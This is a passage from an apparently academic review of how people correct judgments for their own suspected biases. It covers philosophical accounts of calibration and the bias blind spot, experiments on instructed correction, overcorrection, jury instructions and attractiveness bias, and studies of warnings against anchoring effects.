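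Schoenfield thinks each version has a serious fault. She accepts the complaint that the simple version counts almost anyone as rational if she thinks she is reliable and is correspondingly confident. She objects to the other version because the 60% figure measures how often the doctor's own judgment is right, so it is odd to apply it to a conclusion the doctor may not have reached. She also shows how such a rule can make someone correct twice for the same bias. A parent is 0.8 confident that her child will win a dance competition, then learns that her confidence in her children has always been 0.2 too high. She infers that the evidence supports 0.6. If the rule requires a credence 0.2 below whatever the evidence supports, she must now go down to 0.4.

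In the notation of this report's first section, *J* is 0.8, the bias is 0.2 and *T* is 0.6. The bias is in *J*, so a correction has to start from *J*, and once the parent reaches *T* there is no bias left to remove. Schoenfield tentatively suggests a similar solution, which is to treat calibrationism as a principle for reasoning from a judgment one has already reached, rather than as an account of which beliefs the evidence supports. On that reading, Anna has sensibly adjusted a bad judgment, just as someone who removes a bias perfectly may still have a poor *T*.

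Schoenfield's later paper finds a limit to treating one's own reasoning as an instrument. Suppose the pilot doubts her grasp of what the fuel gauges show. To end up at 0.5 when she learns of the hypoxia, she must already have been 0.5 confident that the readings support having enough fuel. But then, given the principles linking beliefs about the fuel to beliefs about what the readings support, the readings alone cannot have made it rational for her to be confident, as the case assumed they did. Schoenfield suggests distinguishing what a person would say at once from what she would conclude after careful thought. The pilot can then base her quick opinion on her considered one, as she would on an instrument reading, and stop relying on it when ground control calls. Someone wondering how an asking price has affected her valuation can avoid the difficulty, because that is an ordinary factual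 question and she need not doubt what rationality requires.

### Judging oneself biased

Each of these rules requires an estimate of the judge's own bias or reliability, which she may have no good way to get. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks when people may dismiss those who disagree with them as biased. One common argument is that someone has made a mistake through bias, and since it wasn't me, it must have been them. Ballantyne quotes the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who admits to reasoning roughly like this because he thinks he has more self-knowledge than many other academics.

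Ballantyne replies that the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people, is evidence against the claim "it wasn't me". A pilot who may be short of oxygen cannot rule this out by noticing that her thoughts feel clear, and needs something like an oxygen detector. Likewise, a person who looks inward for bias may mostly find a memory of having tried hard to be fair. Ballantyne thinks people seldom have good reason to believe they have debiased themselves, and concludes that they should hold many controversial opinions less confidently.

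The derivation partly supports him. If people underestimate their own biases, *b*\* is too small and the best fraction rises, possibly above one. If they also exaggerate other people's biases, as Ballantyne says they sometimes do, they should correct less for those. But the blind spot is a finding about how people rate themselves compared with others, so it does not give a figure for *w* on its own. A person can rate herself as less biased than others while being roughly right about herself and too harsh on them. The teacher from the first section could get a figure by marking one batch of essays without names and a similar batch with them.

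In *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Thomas Kelly goes further than Ballantyne about introspection, arguing that its unreliability as a test of one's own bias is necessary and not just an empirical finding. Yet according to the review of his book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he also holds that someone who is in fact unbiased will generally be better placed to resist sceptical pressure than someone who is biased. The reviewer objects with the story of Truenorth, who has a reliable compass in his head but no evidence that he has it. Blindfolded and spun round, Truenorth points north ten times out of ten, but the reviewer considers him no more rational than a lucky guesser.

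In the four bicycle cases, two-thirds correction reduces the mean squared error from 400 to 89 when the asking price has biased the buyer, and raises it from 0 to 44 when it has not. An unbiased buyer would therefore do better not to correct. But a buyer who believes the bias is 10 could be in either position and cannot tell which, so she has to choose one policy for both, and correcting is the better choice.

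Kelly also argues that rationality can sometimes require a person to be biased. The two-thirds rule is a mild statistical parallel, since it has a small systematic error of 3.3 but is more accurate overall.

### The case against trying

Elster thought deliberate debiasing had little value, and added that people can learn to distrust their judgment more easily than they can improve it. That distrust is useful in the derivation, because a buyer who knows that her beliefs about bias are unreliable can choose a smaller *w*. She will still correct too little in some cases and needlessly in others, as the table shows, but a well-chosen *w* never does worse on average than leaving the judgment alone.

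Elster's pessimism is better founded when people are unsure of the direction of their bias. Suppose a bias is always 20 points, equally likely to be up or down, and the judge knows its size but gets its direction right only three times in four. If she corrects fully, she is exactly right three-quarters of the time and off by 40 points otherwise. Her mean squared error is 400, the same as if she had done nothing. Correcting by half reduces it to 300. If she guesses the direction no better than chance, E[*bb*\*] is zero, any correction increases her mean squared error, and Elster's pessimism is justified.

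Elster also suspected that anyone able to improve a biased judgment might not have needed to. But people can learn about a bias from outside evidence. A teacher can learn from anonymous marking that she gives pupils she dislikes eight points too few, and add the eight points back, even if she still sees their essays the same way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, worries less about how large corrections are than about whose beliefs get corrected. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, he recalls telling his mother that events that experts are 99% confident in happen only about 70% of the time, and hastily adding that she should apply this scepticism to herself as well. She was delighted and said she would use it all the time. Another acquaintance learned that experts are overconfident, declared that they could not be trusted, and then made an elaborate forecast of his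 own. Yudkowsky also cites research by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that people, especially the politically knowledgeable, work harder to find flaws in arguments against their side. That research concerns knowledge of politics, so the evidence that knowing about biases has the same effect is mostly anecdotal.

Even a perfect correction can, in principle, make an estimate worse if it is applied to only one of two opposing biases. Suppose a new bus route will carry 100 passengers a day. Ann, who wants it, predicts 120, and Ben, who doesn't, predicts 80. If Ann averages the two predictions, their errors cancel and she gets 100. Now she learns about motivated reasoning, works out correctly that Ben's opposition has lowered his figure by 20, and raises it to 100. Because she leaves her own figure at 120, the average becomes 110. If she dismisses Ben's prediction altogether, she is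 back at 120.

Ann may not notice that she is being selective. Kelly observes in *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* (2024) that people tend to see those who share their views as less biased, and that they often respond to an accusation of bias by making one in return. On his account, bias is typically a systematic departure from a norm, so if Ann thinks 120 is a fair reading of the evidence, only Ben will seem biased to her.

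Yudkowsky also warns people who do apply the lesson to themselves. In *The Sin of Underconfidence* (2009), he points out that someone who knows she is biased, but not by how much, may keep correcting a little more until she has gone too far. She may then pass up opportunities and avoid problems she could have solved. In the derivation, if the bicycle buyer subtracts the whole of her believed bias and then, still uneasy, subtracts it again, *w* is 2 and her mean squared error is 600, three times what it would have been without any correction. Her unease gave her no new information about the asking price, so it was no reason to subtract again.

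Squared error penalizes an answer that is 10 too high as much as one that is 10 too low, but in practice one error often does more harm than the other. A pilot who is 60% confident that she has enough fuel should still turn back, because a 40% chance of running out over the ocean is far too high. She can account for that danger in her decision without lowering her confidence. If she lowers her confidence to 40% to be safe and then also demands a wide safety margin, she has counted the same danger twice.

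## Experiments that tell people to remove a bias

How far someone should correct for a bias depends on its size and on how well she can estimate it. Most people know neither. To test how people correct anyway, psychologists usually give all participants the same biasing information and ask only some of them to correct for it. The difference between the two groups is the average correction. These experiments often have no neutral control group, which makes it harder to tell whether the correction was too large.

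### Reminding people of an influence

Some experimenters only draw attention to the influence and leave people to decide what to do about it. Before Strack and colleagues had students rate Thomas, the research assistant who passes exam questions to a friend, they asked about half of the students four questions about the earlier tone task. One was whether they could tell the two kinds of tone apart, and the others were about the adjectives and nouns that came with the tones. The students had 40 seconds to answer, and nobody suggested that the words might affect their opinion of Thomas. The reminder still reversed the effect of the words on how likeable they found him.

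Earlier researchers had found that people who could recall the words from a priming task tended to show contrast. This was only a correlation, and people who think harder about a judgment may also better remember what came before it. Strack and colleagues chose who received the reminder, which makes it much more likely that awareness of the words caused the contrast.

The same reversal appeared on a second nine-point scale, which ran from dishonest to helpful. Without the reminder, students rated Thomas 6.15 after the friendly words and 4.60 after the dishonourable ones. With the reminder, they rated him 5.65 after the friendly words and 6.91 after the dishonourable ones.

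The reminder raised Thomas's ratings on the two scales by 2.0 and 2.3 points after the dishonourable words, but lowered them by only half a point after the friendly ones. Robert Wyer and his colleagues had seen a similar imbalance when they told people to disregard something they had read about a person. They suspected that people expect others to be fairly decent, and so assume bad information has distorted their opinion more than good information. If so, *b*\* is larger for an unflattering influence than for a flattering one, even when the two biases are the same size.

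Strack and colleagues also suggest a way to tell whether people have changed their picture of Thomas or only shifted their answer. A new picture should change everything else they think about him, but if they only shifted their answer, the bias should remain in any other answer they did not think to shift. The students' free descriptions of Thomas fit neither account well. The reminder removed the effect of the words from the descriptions, which shifting the ratings would not have done, but it did not reverse the effect, as a new picture should have. With only about twenty students in each group, this result may just be noise.

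### Correcting in either direction

The students who rated Thomas moved their ratings away from the words they had heard, so their corrections fit every theory of correction. In a 1993 article, Petty and colleagues looked for a case in which the theories disagree. They first asked people how various contexts would affect their judgment of various targets. People expected contrast from some pairings and assimilation from others. The researchers then picked a context that people expected to cause contrast. People given no instruction did show contrast, while those asked to correct moved their ratings towards the context.

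Vaughn and Weary (2003), in *Causal uncertainty and correction of judgments*, describe a task used in this research. People think about the weather in tropical holiday destinations and then rate the weather in places in the American Midwest. They generally believe that thinking about the tropics makes the Midwest seem worse. They are told to correct for the bias but not which way it runs, so they have to work out the direction themselves.

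In a third experiment, Petty and colleagues found that a change in how people used the rating scale did not account for the corrections. Someone who had just been thinking about Hawaii might give Indianapolis a 3 and mean that it is a poor place for a beach holiday. The instruction could then bring her back to the ordinary meaning of the numbers without changing her opinion of Indianapolis, and the experiment tested for this. In a fourth experiment, cues subtler than an outright instruction had the same effect on the ratings.

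Petty and colleagues later cited Wegener and Petty's 1995 follow-up as evidence that measured naive theories predict the direction and size of people's corrections, and that people correct even when the context has not affected them. Together the two articles are the best support for the flexible correction model, because the researchers measured the beliefs first.

A stricter test compares each person's correction with her own belief. Petty and colleagues describe one, from unpublished data. Listeners first said, in what looked like a separate study, how they thought white noise affects people's reactions to speakers and messages. They then heard a persuasive message through static that made it hard to follow, and were all asked to correct for the noise. The more strongly a listener believed that noise makes people react badly, the more favourably she rated the speaker and the message. This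 is hard to explain unless listeners were correcting, since someone who expects noise to be off-putting would otherwise probably give lower ratings. However, nobody heard a clean recording, so we cannot tell whether the listeners corrected by the right amount. Asking them about noise beforehand may also have given some of them a theory they would not otherwise have used.

### Correcting for a bias that was not there

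Petty and colleagues applied the idea to persuasion in 1998. Students at Ohio State University read an interview with a college official who had once worked at the University of Michigan, a rival institution. He either praised Ohio State's students as more engaged than Michigan's or called them less mature. The students then read his speech proposing that students be required to pass comprehensive exams to graduate. He gave either four strong arguments, such as higher starting salaries for graduates, or four weak ones, such as that the exams would motivate students by making them more anxious.

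The first study had 120 students in eight groups of about fifteen. After the speech, the researchers asked half the students not to let "non-speech factors", such as their opinion of the speaker, influence their ratings. The scores are standardised, with 0 close to the average opinion of the exams. Without the instruction, support was 0.18 after the likeable speaker and −0.35 after the dislikeable one. With it, support was −0.07 after the likeable speaker and 0.23 after the dislikeable one. The 0.53 gap in favour of the likeable speaker had become a 0.30 gap in favour of the dislikeable one.

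There is fairly good evidence that the instruction changed the speaker's effect (*p* < .01), but the original gap did not reach the usual threshold for significance, and Petty and colleagues describe the reversal as slight. Most of the change came from students who had read the dislikeable speaker, who moved up by 0.58. Those who had read the likeable speaker moved down by 0.25, a drop that could easily be chance. As with Thomas, people corrected more for an unfavourable influence.

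The strong and weak arguments tested whether the instruction simply made students think harder about the exams. If it had, the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments should have widened. It did not, and Petty and colleagues conclude that correcting for a bias is a different activity from weighing the evidence. But students received the instruction only after reading the speech, so they may have had little chance to think about the arguments again.

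In the second study, all 56 students read the strong arguments. The researchers got half of them to read carefully by saying that the exams might start the following year and giving them only one digit to remember. They told the others that the exams might start in ten years, and had them hold a seven-digit number in mind while they read. Just before the students gave their opinions, half of each group read a request not to let their personal feelings towards the speaker influence their judgment. Scores could range from −16 to 16.

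| Readers | Instruction to correct | Likeable speaker | Dislikeable speaker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted | No | 12.14 | 6.00 | +6.14 |
| Careful | No | 9.00 | 8.43 | +0.57 |
| Both kinds averaged | No | 10.57 | 7.21 | +3.36 |
| Both kinds averaged | Yes | 9.29 | 11.64 | −2.35 |

Without the instruction, the speaker mattered a great deal to distracted readers and hardly at all to careful ones. The instruction moved the average gap by 5.71 points, from +3.36 to −2.35. Petty and colleagues give numerical corrected scores only for the two groups combined, but they found no sign that the groups corrected by different amounts. If both groups moved by 5.71, the correction would have removed nearly all of the distracted readers' bias, leaving a gap of +0.43, but given the careful readers a new bias in the opposite direction, with a gap of −5.14.

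The flexible correction model predicts this unneeded correction. The careful readers had apparently formed their opinions from the arguments, but they were told that the speaker might have affected those opinions. They could not check whether this had happened, so they corrected for the effect they would have expected the speaker to have.

The study had no control group that read the speech without knowing who gave it, but the design can still show that people corrected too far. All the students read the same arguments, so readers unaffected by the speaker should give the same average score whichever speaker they had. A gap in favour of the dislikeable speaker shows that at least one group overcorrected, but not which group or by how much.

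The study had only fifty-six students in eight groups, an average of seven per group, so the claim that careful readers had no bias to correct rests on about fourteen people. Even the difference between +6.14 and +0.57 did not quite reach significance, and Petty and colleagues report no separate test of the reversal among careful readers. The real bias among those readers could well have been two or three points, but it would have had to be nearly six for their correction to be accurate. The study makes unneeded correction plausible, but estimating the size of the effect would require repeating it with far more readers.

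The sample was small partly because Petty and colleagues left out the later sessions and analysed them separately. They did this because the speaker had worked at Michigan, which, about halfway through the planned experiment, beat a previously undefeated Ohio State football team for the second year running and all but ended Ohio State's hopes of a national championship. The reason is sensible, but they made the decision after the experiment had started, and the main result depends on it.

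The students who took part after the defeat did not correct at all. On an eleven-point scale of how hard they had tried to ignore their reactions to the speaker, they averaged 5.1 with the instruction and 4.8 without it. Students who took part before the defeat had averaged 8.2 with the instruction and 6.9 without it. After the defeat, the speaker's likeability also seemed to matter more to careful readers than to distracted ones, perhaps because angry students who had time to think used it to argue against him. Petty and colleagues suggest that people may not correct for strong feelings they consider justified, even when asked to.

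### Warnings that leave the decision to the judge

Both of these instructions told students what to ignore. Outside the laboratory, advice is often vaguer, and people have to decide for themselves whether anything has biased them. *The smell of bias* reported that such conditional warnings work only when the source of the bias is obvious, but Stapel fabricated data in other papers, so the finding needs support from other researchers.

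Vaughn and Weary reused its procedure. They had 195 students think about the Bahamas, Hawaii and Jamaica and then rate the weather in Indianapolis, Kansas City and Des Moines on a nine-point scale. Some of the students first read a request to adjust for anything they felt "may have an unwanted influence" on their ratings. To vary how obvious the source of bias was, they had some students rate the islands and others only read their names. Whether students rated the islands or only read their names made no difference, so Vaughn and Weary did not reproduce the central finding of *The smell of bias*. This is weak evidence against that finding, since rating the islands may not have made them more noticeable.

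Vaughn and Weary found that the effect of the warning depended on causal uncertainty, which is how often and how strongly people doubt that they understand why things happen, including their own reactions. Among students who received the warning, the more uncertain ones rated the Midwestern cities higher, a correction towards Hawaii. Without the warning, uncertainty made no difference. In a pilot study, causal uncertainty had been unrelated to people's beliefs about how a dream holiday destination affects their opinion of ordinary places, so the uncertain students seem to have been more willing to act on a belief that most people share.

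For a blinded baseline, another 49 students rated the cities without thinking about any islands and gave them 4.86 on average. Vaughn and Weary found no overcorrection relative to that figure, even among the most uncertain students. The experiment supports Petty and Wegener's finding about the direction of correction, with a larger sample than most in this field. But it is not fully independent, because Vaughn and Weary worked in the department at Ohio State where Petty and Wegener had done much of their research, and Weary had helped to collect the white-noise data.

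Their second study used a different bias. Seventy-three students wrote down ten words beginning with *r* and ten with *r* as the third letter. The first task is easier, so people tend to wrongly conclude that words beginning with *r* are more common. Half of the students received a conditional warning before estimating which kind was more common. Again, the more uncertain students corrected more after the warning, but Vaughn and Weary concluded that even the most uncertain did not correct enough.

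That conclusion is in some doubt because Vaughn and Weary report two different average estimates for students who had not done the word task, 3.84 in their text and 6.16 in the note to their graph. These are the same answer counted from opposite ends of a nine-point scale. Higher numbers on the graph stand for more words with *r* in third place, so 3.84 seems to be the right figure for it. In that case, a student who answered 5 after the warning had moved past the average for students who had not done the task, although she was still wrong about how common the two kinds of word are in English. People who have never done the task already believe that words beginning with *r* are more common, so completely undoing its effect would still leave students with that mistake.

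In the second study, the warning moved estimates away from the bias among the most uncertain students and towards it among the least uncertain. If Vaughn and Weary had compared only the averages of the warned and unwarned groups, they might have concluded that the warning did very little. The pattern among the least uncertain students may have been a fluke, though. They had corrected unexpectedly well without a warning, and Vaughn and Weary did not find this again when they repeated the unwarned half of the study with 41 new students.

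### Evidence that jurors must disregard

Judges regularly tell jurors to disregard evidence they have heard. Wegener and colleagues applied the flexible correction model to such instructions and argued that the result should depend on how jurors think the evidence has affected them. To correct for the evidence, a juror also has to regard its influence as unwanted, and she may disagree with the judge about that.

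Sommers and Kassin (2001), in *On the Many Impacts of Inadmissible Testimony*, tested this with mock jurors who read a summary of a trial. In some versions the prosecution had an incriminating wiretap, which the judge either admitted or ruled inadmissible, because the recording was unreliable or because obtaining it had violated due process. Jurors disregarded the unreliable recording but not the unlawful one. Sommers and Kassin had predicted this, reasoning that jurors want to reach a just verdict. An unlawful recording can still be good evidence of what the defendant did, so a juror who lets it influence her may be doing what she thinks is right. The court would consider this a failure to correct for a bias, but she may see no bias to correct, much as the Ohio State students may have seen no reason to ignore their dislike of a Michigan man.

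Only jurors high in need for cognition, meaning people who enjoy thinking hard, made this distinction. They also showed signs of overcorrection. When the judge excluded the wiretap as unreliable, they thought the defendant less likely to be guilty than jurors who read a version of the case without it did. The no-wiretap group gave Sommers and Kassin a baseline that Strack and colleagues lacked. Their result is also evidence against the idea that people who think more carefully correct better.

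Strack and colleagues describe an earlier simulated trial, run by Hatvany and Strack in 1980, in which jurors learned that evidence they had already heard was invalid. Jurors who had heard incriminating evidence that was later discredited found the defendant less guilty than jurors who had never heard it. Jurors corrected less when the discredited evidence pointed to the defendant's innocence. This is the third setting in which people corrected more for an unfavourable influence, after the ratings of Thomas and the speeches about exams.

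In a 1982 study, Shaffer and Case gave some jurors information that subtly implied the defendant was gay, but told none of them to correct for bias. The information made no difference to highly dogmatic jurors, but less dogmatic ones were more lenient towards him than towards a heterosexual defendant. Strack and colleagues think these jurors were worried about being prejudiced and adjusted too far. However, the verdict ratings would have been the same if these jurors had simply felt sympathy for a gay defendant.

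People rated the job applicant in *Overcorrection* more highly after a negative letter about her turned out to be irrelevant, which fits the same pattern. The article argues that people who add a piece of information and then subtract it systematically subtract too much. Because evidence in court is often presented and later refuted, the article uses this tendency to explain several features of how courts establish facts.

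Withdrawn evidence often still affects what a person should believe, but all of these comparisons with a control group assume that it doesn't. Suppose a prosecutor's main exhibit is a recording that turns out to be unreliable. A juror may reasonably conclude from the prosecutor's reliance on it that the rest of the case is probably weak too. She would then think the defendant less likely to be guilty than a juror who never heard of the recording would, without having overcorrected. The same is true of a discredited witness. An experimenter could avoid the problem by withdrawing the evidence for a reason unrelated to the person or case being judged. For example, if a clerk had mistakenly put an unfavorable letter about someone else in an applicant's file, removing it would give no information about the applicant being rated, and a rating above the baseline would be much better evidence of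 overcorrection.

Many mock-jury studies have found that telling jurors to disregard evidence has little effect, and some have found that it makes the evidence more influential. The studies do not generally find that jurors correct too much. Overcorrection seems to happen only under particular conditions, such as when jurors accept the reason for the instruction and are willing to make an effort to follow it.

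### Whether a warning has to name the bias

People cannot correct for an influence they do not know about, so a general request to be fair may achieve little. *The Impact of Awareness on Reducing Social Bias in Behavior* (Axt, 2017) compared four established ways of reducing bias in a mock admissions task, and all four made people favour attractive applicants less. Each method pointed out that applicants differed in attractiveness and asked people to be fair. When Axt tested these two elements separately, only pointing out the difference had an effect.

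Axt, Casola and Nosek tested this on a much larger scale in *Reducing Social Judgment Biases May Require Identifying the Potential Source of Bias* (2019). Their seven preregistered studies had more than 7,000 participants in total and are some of the strongest evidence on instructed correction. Participants used academic records to choose applicants for an honour society. The applicants also differed in attractiveness and in whether they belonged to the participant's own group. Asking people to avoid one of these biases reduced it slightly (r = .095) and had almost no effect on the other. An effect of that size accounts for less than 1% of the variation in people's bias.

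The flexible correction model can explain why the benefit did not spread to other biases. A person who has heard that good looks may sway her knows which bias to look for and probably has a theory about its direction, but the warning gives her no reason to think about group membership. The model does not explain the small size of the effect as easily, unless most people believed that their own bias was tiny.

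Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*, asked researchers around the world for their best ideas for reducing this bias and received thirty entries. Entries could take up to seven minutes but could not explicitly mention physical attractiveness, because the organisers wanted methods that would also work against other biases.

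Participants decided whether to accept each of 64 applicants. Every application showed two grade averages, an interview score, a rating of the recommendation letters and a photograph. Converted to a common scale, the four qualifications added up to 14 for the stronger applicants and 13 for the weaker ones. Each application was equally likely to appear with a more attractive or a less attractive face, so looks were unrelated to merit.

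Roy and colleagues separated two kinds of error. Noise is how poorly a judge tells strong applicants from weak ones, and bias is how much lower the judge sets the bar for attractive applicants than for less attractive ones. In the control group of the first round, with 400 people, the average difference between the two bars was 0.10, where zero would mean no bias. Axt and Lai had earlier found that asking people not to favour a group reduced bias but did not reduce noise.

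Seven of the entries warned people about bias in general terms or taught them general ways to overcome it. One explained the bias blind spot and advised people to examine their decisions as an outside observer would. Another described how orchestras put up screens to hide auditioning musicians, and suggested that participants cover the photograph with a hand. None of the seven reliably reduced the bias, and neither did another entry that had people read a common jury instruction before they began.

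General warnings may still reduce bias a little. Six of the seven groups showed slightly less bias than the control group, by between 0.06 and 0.11 standard deviations. With about 350 people in each group, the contest had a good chance of detecting only effects of about 0.21 or more. In the studies by Axt, Casola and Nosek, naming the bias reduced it by about 0.19 standard deviations, so even a warning as effective as theirs might have gone undetected. Participants in one of the seven groups saw pictures of a more attractive set of people and a less attractive set, and were told that people tend to judge one set as more competent because of their faces. This came close to naming the bias, but its effect was no clearer than the others'.

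More successful entries gave people a concrete way to choose. One, the "Two-Out-of-Three Rule", cut the bias from 0.10 to 0.04 in the first round. In a second round with new participants, the bias was 0.02 with the rule and 0.12 without it. The rule also raised accuracy from about 67% to about 80%. People who follow such a rule do not have to know that they favour attractive people, or estimate by how much, because they decide without using the photograph. This is close to the avoidance that Wilson and Brekke recommend.

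Because the unbiased answer is known, the task can also reveal overcorrection. If people made too much allowance for looks, they would set a lower bar for the less attractive applicants, and the difference would be negative. In the first round, the average difference was not negative in any of the thirty intervention groups. But Roy and colleagues did not allow the interventions to name attractiveness, and that kind of instruction is the most likely to provoke a large correction. Vaughn and Weary also found no overcorrection in the weather ratings after a vague warning.

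Some participants may have overcorrected even though the average was positive. In the control group, the average difference was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.43. If individual scores followed a bell curve, about 40% of the participants set a lower bar for the *less* attractive applicants, although nobody had asked them to correct for anything. Some of them may have been compensating for a bias they suspected in themselves. Others may have had no bias and made no correction, since 64 decisions are few enough for chance alone to produce a difference in either direction. To tell these two groups apart, an experimenter would need many more decisions from each person, with and without the photographs.

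## Experiments that warn people about anchors

Anchoring is the pull of a number on a later estimate. The effect is large and experimenters know its direction in advance, whereas many of the biases in the last section were small or hard to measure. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than a number that seemed to come from a wheel of fortune, then asked them to estimate the exact percentage. The average estimate was 45% among people who had considered 65%, and 25% among people who had considered 10%.

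*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which stayed large after allowing for journals' preference for positive findings. Expertise offers little protection. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) describes a 1987 study in which experienced estate agents inspected a house and received full details of it. Their valuations still differed by more than $7,000, almost 10% of the house's value, depending on the listing price. But a listing price, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, carries some information, so the agents were not necessarily wrong to use it.

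People seldom notice an anchor's effect on them. In one experiment in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996), participants copied out numbers for what they thought was a handwriting study. They then estimated, in an apparently unrelated health survey, how many students would get cancer in the next 40 years. Most of them (86%) said the numbers had not affected their answer. But even among those who said this, the average estimate was 3,110 for people who had copied five pages of numbers and 1,402 for people who had copied one page. Some of them may have been right, since *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found weak or no effects from numbers that people merely happen to see. The effect is more reliable when people first compare the anchor with the quantity they are estimating, as they did in most of the experiments below.

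### Measuring an anchor's pull

The usual measure is the **anchoring index**, which Jacowitz and Kahneman used in 1995:

anchoring index = (average estimate after high anchor − average estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference to the average estimate, and an index of 1 means that the average estimates were as far apart as the anchors. If a warning works, the index should fall towards 0. If it falls below 0, the average estimate is higher after the low anchor than after the high one, so at least one group has overcorrected.

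Researchers can calculate the index without a control group, but then they cannot tell how much each anchor contributed, as with the likeable and dislikeable speakers. If people who had never seen the wheel would have said 35%, each anchor moved the average by ten points. If they would have said 25%, the low anchor had no effect and the high anchor moved the average by twenty points.

### Three explanations and what they imply for a warning

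Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. Suppose someone has to estimate the length of the Mississippi, which is about 2,320 miles, after considering whether it is longer than 1,200 miles. She starts at 1,200, decides that this is too low and tries 1,500. That still seems too low, so she tries 1,800, which seems plausible, and stops. Had she started at 3,500, she would have adjusted downward and stopped at the upper end of what she finds plausible. If this explanation is right, a warning should help, because she only has to keep adjusting for longer.

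Mussweiler and Strack proposed a different explanation of anchoring, the selective accessibility model. When someone is asked whether a river is longer or shorter than 3,500 miles, she considers whether it could be that long, and so remembers facts that fit, such as how many states it passes through. Those facts are still on her mind when she estimates the length. They may all be true, but they are a biased selection. If she is warned about the anchor and checks her answer, she will probably check it against the same facts, and it will seem about right.

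Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon suggested in 2012 that an anchor distorts the response scale without changing the underlying judgment. After someone estimating a river's length has thought about 3,500 miles, 2,000 miles may sound short, so she chooses a larger number even though she pictures the same river as before. Thinking harder about the river would then do little good, because her picture of it was never biased. She would do better to answer in a way the anchor had not affected, for instance by naming another river of about the same length.

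None of these explanations is secure. If people adjust step by step and stop too early, hurrying them should make anchoring stronger. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, with four studies and 898 participants, and found almost no effect of time (*r* = 0.02). Two of the studies are weak evidence because their unusual response formats seem to have removed the anchoring effect that time pressure was meant to strengthen. The fourth study is more convincing. Its 368 participants took about four seconds per answer under time pressure and ten seconds without it, and the anchors affected both groups about equally. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues suggest that people may move away from the anchor and then back towards it, so extra time would not necessarily take them further away. They also consider selective accessibility falsified,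 citing work by other researchers.

A fourth possibility is that large adjustments feel excessive. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports seven studies with 5,279 participants. People were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when 6 was the most they were allowed than when the limit was 15. The lower limit made 6 look like an extreme choice, though it gave no information about the right answer. Someone who accepts that an anchor has affected her might still adjust too little for this reason.

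### Warnings and prizes

Wilson and colleagues ran the most detailed early test of warnings. They asked 408 psychology students at the University of Virginia how many doctors the local phone book listed. All the students said they knew little about the subject. Most of them first copied down an "ID number" and judged whether it was higher or lower than the number of doctors. A control group saw no ID number, and its estimates served as the baseline.

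The warnings explained that a number in someone's head can influence later answers, and asked students not to let this happen. The researchers also told some students that large numbers raise people's estimates, which is true, and told others that large numbers lower them, which is false. They gave the warning at different points, and one group received it only after answering and could then revise their answers.

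| Group | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| No anchor | 219 |
| Correct warning, before the ID number | 487 |
| Correct warning that mentioned the ID number, before seeing it | 539 |
| The same warning, after copying the ID number | 501 |
| False warning that large numbers lower estimates | 641 |
| First estimate of the group that received its warning afterwards | 745 |

Every group that saw the ID number gave higher estimates than the control group, and no warned group differed reliably from the group that saw the number without a warning. But each group had only about 45 students, and their guesses varied enormously, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the warnings. Students who received the warning after answering lowered their estimates significantly, though their revised estimates were still well above the control group's.

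Students who received the false warning gave higher estimates than those who had received a correct one beforehand. The flexible correction model predicts this, because students should use what they have just been told about the direction of the bias. The difference was significant (*p* < .05) when the researchers compared these students with three correctly warned groups combined, but not when they compared the groups two at a time. Some students may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, although Wilson and colleagues think this unlikely because the answers were anonymous.

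None of the warnings told students how large the bias was, so they had to rely on their own beliefs about its size. Afterwards they rated the ID number's influence on a scale where 5 meant no effect and higher numbers meant it had raised the estimate. They gave themselves 5.23 on average and other people 5.53. The type of warning changed their beliefs about other people's answers but not about their own. Those who said the number had no effect on them gave an average estimate of 365 doctors, 146 more than the control group. In the notation of the first section, their *b*\* was zero and their bias was about 146 doctors.

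However, these ratings are a little ambiguous. A student who noticed the anchor's influence and believed she had removed it could honestly say that it had no effect on her final answer. Her rating would then make it seem that she had no naive theory of the bias, even though she had acted on one.

In a smaller experiment with 58 students, Wilson and colleagues offered dinner for two to whoever gave the most accurate answer. Some students competed on the question about doctors, and the rest on a later question about varieties of rice. The anchor's effect was no smaller for students competing on the doctors question. Those students rated themselves as less influenced than other people (5.18 against 5.63), while those competing on the rice question rated themselves as more influenced (5.75 against 5.33). The prize seems to have made students more confident that they had resisted the anchor without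 helping them do so. Only about twenty students gave these ratings, though, so the experiment needs repeating.

### Anchors that people supply themselves

Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich thought warnings had failed because researchers were using the wrong kind of anchor. Someone asked when George Washington became president may think of 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and count forward from it. They came up with that anchor themselves and know it is too early. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, people who described their reasoning mentioned adjusting only from anchors of this kind. Epley and Gilovich proposed that people adjust from their own anchors through effort, whereas an anchor supplied by someone else biases which facts come to mind.

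If so, a warning should help only with anchors that people generate themselves. In *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, Epley and Gilovich (2005) reported that warnings and financial incentives affected answers only when people generated the anchor, not when the experimenter provided it.

The result for warnings, which came from 48 people at a Boston train station, has not replicated. Smith and Norris (2019), in *Forewarning Does Not Increase Adjustment From Self-Generated Anchors*, repeated the experiment with 207 students online, 195 students in a laboratory and 197 local residents. They warned people by describing an estate agent who misprices a house because she is thinking of the last one she valued, and asked them to adjust enough to give their most accurate estimate. People who read the warning adjusted slightly more in one sample, no differently in another and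 less in the third. The warning had no effect across the three samples combined, which included twelve times as many people as the original experiment.

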